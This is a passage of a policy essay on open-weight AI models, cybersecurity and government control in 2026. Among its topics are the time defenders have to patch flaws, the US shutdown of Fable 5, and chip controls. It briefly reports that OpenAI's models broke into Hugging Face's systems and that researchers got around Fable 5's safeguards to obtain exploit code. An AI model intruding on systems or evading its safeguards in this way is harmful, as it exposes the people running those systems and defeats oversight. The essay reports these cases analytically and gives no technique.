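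*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models best at hacking. An open-weights developer could still wait much longer than two weeks, or until the makers of the most important software had finished patching it. The commercial cost would be high, because a model released six months late would probably no longer be the best open model.

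### The lag as time to prepare

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that can find the same flaws.

For a particular flaw, let *f* be the number of months from the arrival of the closed model until the software's maker has a repair ready. Let *u* be the further months until users install it, and let *L* be the lag. The users are then exposed to attackers with the open model for

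*f* + *u* − *L*

months. If the result is zero or negative, they have finished in time.

Suppose a new closed model can find a serious flaw in a web browser and another in a hospital scanner. The browser's maker takes two months to produce a fix, and users install it within another month. The scanner's maker takes five months because it has to test the fix for medical safety, and hospitals take another six months to install it. The table uses the midpoints of UK AISI's two ranges for the lag.

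| | Time until users are safe | With a lag of 8 months | With a lag of 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 3 months | 5 months to spare | 2.5 months to spare |
| Scanner | 11 months | Exposed for 3 months | Exposed for 5.5 months |

Shortening the lag by 2.5 months makes no difference to the browser's users but nearly doubles the hospitals' exposure. That exposure rises further, to 8.5 months, if the scanner's maker has to wait three months to use the closed model.

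Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how much a well-prepared team can do with early access. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became widely available. But finding a flaw doesn't make users safer until they have the fix. Glasswing and a similar programme, Daybreak, have also since become paid products, as jyn points out.

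A published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can see a fix before the update containing it reaches users. Mozilla explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after an update, to protect people who are slow to install it. Epoch AI tested how well this secrecy works now and reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The attacks required only one click from the victim. For flaws like these, defenders have only the time between publishing the fix and delivering the update, however large the lag between open and closed models.

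Defenders with closed models keep an advantage even after open models reach the level closed models had earlier, because closed models have also improved. Lyptus Research found that open models trail by about 5.7 months in hacking, and that the length of task the best models can handle also doubles every 5.7 months. On those figures, a defender with the best closed model can always handle tasks about twice as long as an attacker with the best open one can. This helps less than it seems to, because any one flaw the defender leaves unrepaired is enough for an attacker.

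Some protections do not depend on finding every flaw in time. A hospital can keep its scanners off the internet, and a company can limit what an intruder can reach from any one machine. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order includes part of a dangerous virus. Automatic updates reduce *u* for everyone who uses a product, much as browser makers' defaults and warnings helped HTTPS spread to sites that had neglected to adopt it.

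In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that preparation was the only realistic response, because open-weight models were making it pointless to restrict closed ones. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were calling on organisations to prepare at the time. The tests published in July suggest that he was early, because the best open models were still well behind Mythos Preview. By September, GLM-5.3 had made him look closer to right. The restrictions were temporary, but they were not pointless, because they had given Mozilla and others several months to work in.

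### The safety case for open weights

Open weights also make some safety work possible. UK AISI says that some research, including some by its own staff, requires access to a model's weights. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers. To measure the full abilities of the American models, CAISI used versions that had some safeguards switched off and are not available to the public.

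A hospital or law firm that runs a model itself doesn't have to send its records to an AI company, so the records can't leak from that company's servers. Open release also spreads power more widely. Under a programme such as Glasswing, a private company decides which organisations get the best defensive tools first, and it may leave out a small firm or a foreign government.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The model's compliance with requests for security work, which had worried CAISI, made it useful to the victim of an attack. The incident also shows that keeping a model's weights private does not prevent it from doing harm, since the harm here came from the developer's own systems.

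The Open Source Initiative says there is no good evidence that people misuse open models more than closed ones. Early experience with GLM-5.3 was consistent with that. On 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

It is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and misuse of open models is harder to see than misuse of closed ones. Anthropic can describe attacks that used Claude because it can read the attackers' requests. When an attacker runs a private copy of GLM-5.3, no company has a record of it, and the victim may never learn which model was involved. We would therefore expect more documented misuse of closed models than of open ones, even if open models were causing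 more damage.

Attackers are already using AI tools that anyone can download. Axios reports that in the week Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, researchers at Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attackers cannot have downloaded GLM-5.3, because Zhipu had not yet released its weights. Open-source agents can also run on closed models. Anthropic reports that public tools such as PentAGI automate each step of an attack, much as the attackers it caught using Claude had done. According to UK AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their own defences. Both measures help against attackers using open or closed models.

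## Can governments hold back or steer open-weight models?

A government that delays dangerous models or limits who can use them might give organisations more time to strengthen their defences. The United States tried both in 2026, though mostly with closed models made by its own companies. The strongest open-weight models came from China, where American rules had much less effect. The roles were nearly reversed in the 1980s, when American agencies paid for open protocols and telephone carriers abroad wanted networks they could control.

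### Eighteen days in June

American policy that summer began with a White House executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other partners. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised compulsory licensing.

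On 9 June Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only the defenders in Project Glasswing could use it. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both versions off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

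The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

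Zhipu made GLM-5.2 available on 13 June, the day after the Commerce order, but only to its subscribers. Many accounts give that as the release date, though Zhipu published the weights on 16 June (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). A day later, nine companies were selling access to the model through OpenRouter. The weights take up 1.51 terabytes, so they fit on an ordinary external drive.

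The episode resembles the failure of the Clipper chip, when foreign encryption products gave buyers an alternative to the chip Washington preferred. A company that lost Fable 5 could switch to GLM-5.2 within days. But GLM-5.2 was only about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so for 18 days the order withheld hacking abilities that no downloadable model had. It also withheld them from defenders, including Glasswing's members, who went two weeks or more without Mythos 5. The order took effect much faster than any encryption rule of the 1990s could have, because Anthropic controlled every copy.

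Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued.

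Published weights had more legal protection than a closed model's API. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights covered some closed models but exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. A law against publishing weights would probably also face a free-speech challenge like Daniel Bernstein's. American courts have not decided whether weights are speech, and that is harder to argue for a file of numbers that no one can read than for source code.

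### The July argument over Chinese models

In July the US government began deciding which companies could use the newest closed models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews.com republished (2026). OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 release to selected partners at the government's request. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said the companies made those decisions themselves.

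Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the same week. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, called the model "concerning" and blamed American restrictions, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race."

Others in Washington wanted to restrict Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, lists several measures that officials had considered the year before and were discussing again:

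- Putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations.
- Making American companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach.
- Using supply-chain rules against the models.
- Publishing official warnings about them.

Officials who worried about innovation had blocked these ideas in 2025, but several had since left. Those who remained reportedly preferred gradual discouragement to a ban. Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The industry letter Nvidia published on 24 July warned against broad restrictions on open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described sanctions as "on the table", according to Lawfare.

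The Entity List was a weaker threat than it sounded, because it mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access unless the government grants a licence. But Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025, and it still released the best open-weight model of June 2026, which hosting companies offered to Americans.

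### A testing scheme for closed models only

On 4 August officials showed AI companies the voluntary testing scheme that the June order had requested. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defined neither term. It excluded all open models, American and Chinese, and stated that nothing in it restricted them after release. During the 30-day review of a closed model, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access and log who used the model. The White House did not plan to publish the scheme.

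Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that this left out the models Washington worried about most. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". An unnamed source told Axios that the scheme relied on companies wanting the US government's approval, and that China did not care about that.

China's indifference doesn't explain why the scheme left out American open-weight models. Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 after release, but the developer of an open-weight model can't add one to every copy, so testing before release matters most for open weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly argues that there is no reason to exempt developers of open models from reducing foreseeable risks, though it calls a ban on such models "a terrible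 idea".

Officials seem to have had doubts as well. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the scheme to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said the White House was preparing to do so.

### No ban by December

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. It was relying instead on bans on government purchases and on support for American competitors, while American companies made their models harder to copy. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique for extracting the model's reasoning.

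In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips. The same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on a seven-month investigation. They found that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track. Their first recommendations are to build an American alternative and to find out which models organisations are running.

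The US government's order to buy OSI products is a discouraging precedent for purchasing rules. It failed largely because manufacturers had not finished the products. A ban on buying Chinese models is easier to follow because agencies can choose from many working American models and switch without waiting for anyone else. Because companies can also choose models independently, a federal purchasing rule would put little pressure on them to do the same. They could go on using Kimi and still exchange documents with the government.

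The committees prefer a different precedent. Congress heard warnings about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think AI models could create a worse problem, since a company can download one, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. Such copies are hard to find, but they are often easier to replace than a radio on a tower, because a business can often switch models by changing its software and testing the results. The committees themselves estimate that replacing a model can take months rather than years.

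### What the EU's law can do

The European Union's AI Act is somewhat more lenient towards open models than closed ones. It applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation required for other models, but it still has to publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The European Commission's guidelines deny the exemption if the licence makes large companies ask permission to use the model, so Meta's Llama licence does not qualify.

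The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. As a rule of thumb,

training calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where the active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion at a time. If a developer trained a model of that design on 30 trillion tokens, the total would be

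6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24

which is below the threshold. Later stages of training also count and could push it over, and the Commission can designate a model that falls short. Even so, a model near the frontier could escape the automatic test because its design is efficient.

From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A company could comply the same day if the model is closed, but copies of an open model would remain in use even after the company took down the official download. Özcan and colleagues, who work at a think tank in Brussels, concluded in 2025 that existing rules were not equipped for models that developers cannot recall.

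The French case against Yahoo suggests that companies will comply if they have businesses in Europe that a court could reach. Amazon and Alibaba, like Yahoo, have such businesses, since both sell cloud services there. A Chinese start-up with no European business has much less to lose. A developer can also exclude Europe from its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to the model from people and companies based in the EU, though it did not physically prevent them from downloading it.

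### What China wants from open models

China's government encourages open models as a matter of policy. The House committees quote the State Council, the country's cabinet, calling for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also cite researchers at a state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that foreign users would come to depend on Chinese technology. State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. The committees want action against China and chose their quotations accordingly, but China's critics and supporters both recognise the strategy of combining free models with public subsidies.

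China's strategy is more like ARPA's support for TCP/IP than Europe's support for OSI, because China is subsidising products that people can use now. But models lack the network effects that kept people on TCP/IP, so China may win a large share of use without being able to keep it.

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public in China must register them with the authorities and follow rules on political content. These rules apply only to services in China, so a foreign company can download a Chinese open-weight model and change its answers. Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. This would be much easier for Beijing than for Washington, because the leading developers of open-weight models are Chinese companies with offices, staff and investors in China. Beijing could order them to stop releasing new models, but that would not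 stop people from using the ones already published.

### Where governments still have control

Anyone could write an internet protocol on an ordinary computer, which left governments little to control except the companies that used it. A frontier model, by contrast, depends on scarce equipment and a few organisations. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a lawyer's analysis of the June order, concludes that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The table lists the main candidates.

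| Control point | What a government can stop or slow | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Training future models; serving millions of users | Use of chips already sold, or made elsewhere |
| Large data centres | Renting computing power to restricted companies | Private use on a few machines |
| Frontier developers | The next release by a company in its territory | Releases by foreign companies |
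| Sites that host weights | Easy downloads | Copies passed on by other means |
| Cloud providers | Most business use | Use on people's own computers |

Chips are the most important of these for future models. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to use advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. This is meant to close a gap that let Chinese developers rent chips abroad that they could not buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared buyers would pass them on.

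The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that this rule, together with American companies' efforts to prevent distillation, threatens methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. But Zhipu purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. If so, American controls can make training in China slower and more expensive but can't prevent it. Any effect on new models would also take months to appear, because developers already have chips and have probably started training their next models.

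Chip controls do far less to limit the use of models that people have already downloaded. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 19 of them to hold GLM-5.2's 1.51 terabytes of weights. If the user compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, which makes the model somewhat less accurate, five chips can hold them. A government has little chance of noticing five chips, but it can see when someone buys and installs the thousands needed to serve millions of users.

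The small number of frontier developers helps a government only if it has power over all of them. Washington can stop Anthropic within hours and could stop Amazon from publishing another Ergo. But as with encryption in the 1990s, people need only one capable foreign supplier to get around a domestic rule. Frontier models cost much more to develop than encryption programs did, however, so there are far fewer possible suppliers this time.

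Hosting sites and cloud providers are intermediaries, like the banks and search engines that governments have used to control the internet. Hugging Face has American offices that a court could act against, and large businesses would probably drop a Chinese model if their cloud provider did. Making hosts liable, which officials discussed in July, might be enough to make that happen. But while people have to get around a block every time they visit a banned website, they need to download a forbidden model only once, and no intermediary is involved after that.

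These control points therefore suit a government that wants to slow the next generation of models or change what most businesses use. Doing either wouldn't have helped much in South Korea, where attackers broke into several of the largest banks in late September and early October. The House committees cite public reports that the attackers used a freely available Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, and anyone who already has both can use them without anything further from their makers.

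### What the main camps propose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban on open-weight models, but Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear technical standards. June's events support the demand for standards. The government shut down a closed model in an evening, but on evidence that, by Anthropic's account, applied equally to models it left alone. A licensing law could stop an American company before it published dangerous weights, which is the only time stopping it would work, but the law would not apply to a Chinese company publishing the same weights from Beijing. Amodei has also long supported strict controls on chip exports, which do affect Chinese developers but would help Anthropic by weakening its competitors.

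Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposes broad limits on open models, and in 2025 he called American chip controls a failure because they had encouraged China to develop its own chips. If Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei's chips, that is good evidence for his view. But Moonshot had to turn away subscribers in July because it had too few computers, which is evidence against it. Controls may cause shortages for several years and still create a competitor later. Nvidia loses sales in either case. Congress has been questioning Huang about export controls and other matters (Betz, 2026, *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*).

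Open-source groups such as Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative want governments to leave open models alone or support them. They have a strong case against a ban, because it would hurt businesses that obey the law and have little effect on criminals who already have the files. The attack on banks in South Korea makes it harder to argue that open models have caused no serious harm, although nobody has shown that the attacker needed an open model rather than a closed one. These groups could oppose a ban and still accept testing before release. Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for safety reasons, and a month of testing would not have put it out of business.

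Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, calls open models "inherently decelerationist" because companies will invest less in frontier models if rivals give similar ones away. He predicts that the state would end up supplying AI as a public service. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that both claims misunderstand how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread. Mozilla estimates that open models earned only about 4% of the industry's revenue, so they can't yet have taken much income from the companies that build frontier models.

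Another group wants the United States to make safer open models of its own. Just Security argues that shutting down American ones would not slow China and would push other countries towards Chinese models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes three ways to support them:

- The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery.
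- Federal agencies that benefit from running their own models would prefer secure American open-weight models to closed ones.
- Closed developers would sell the right to distil their models to American makers of open ones.

The promised payments avoid OSI's main problem, because the government would not make anyone use an unfinished product. They are closer to the commitments that European telephone operators made to GSM, which gave manufacturers a reason to invest. They might also move cautious businesses away from Chinese models. They would do less to prevent misuse, since an attacker can download a more dangerous model instead of the safer one.

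In December, the best American open-weight model was about six months behind the closed leaders. Hedlin's proposal to sell distillation rights would presumably shorten that gap by giving open-weight developers legal access to the closed models' answers. If the new models' safeguards were removable, defenders would have less time to prepare. The plan therefore depends on protections such as filtered training data, which are hard to apply to hacking.

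Hedlin also thinks strong American open models would make an agreement with China more likely, because both governments would be restricting their own companies. At present, Washington would be asking Beijing to limit open models, where China leads, so Beijing could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. An agreement to test open models before release would cover nearly all the companies able to build a dangerous one, which no American or European law can do alone.
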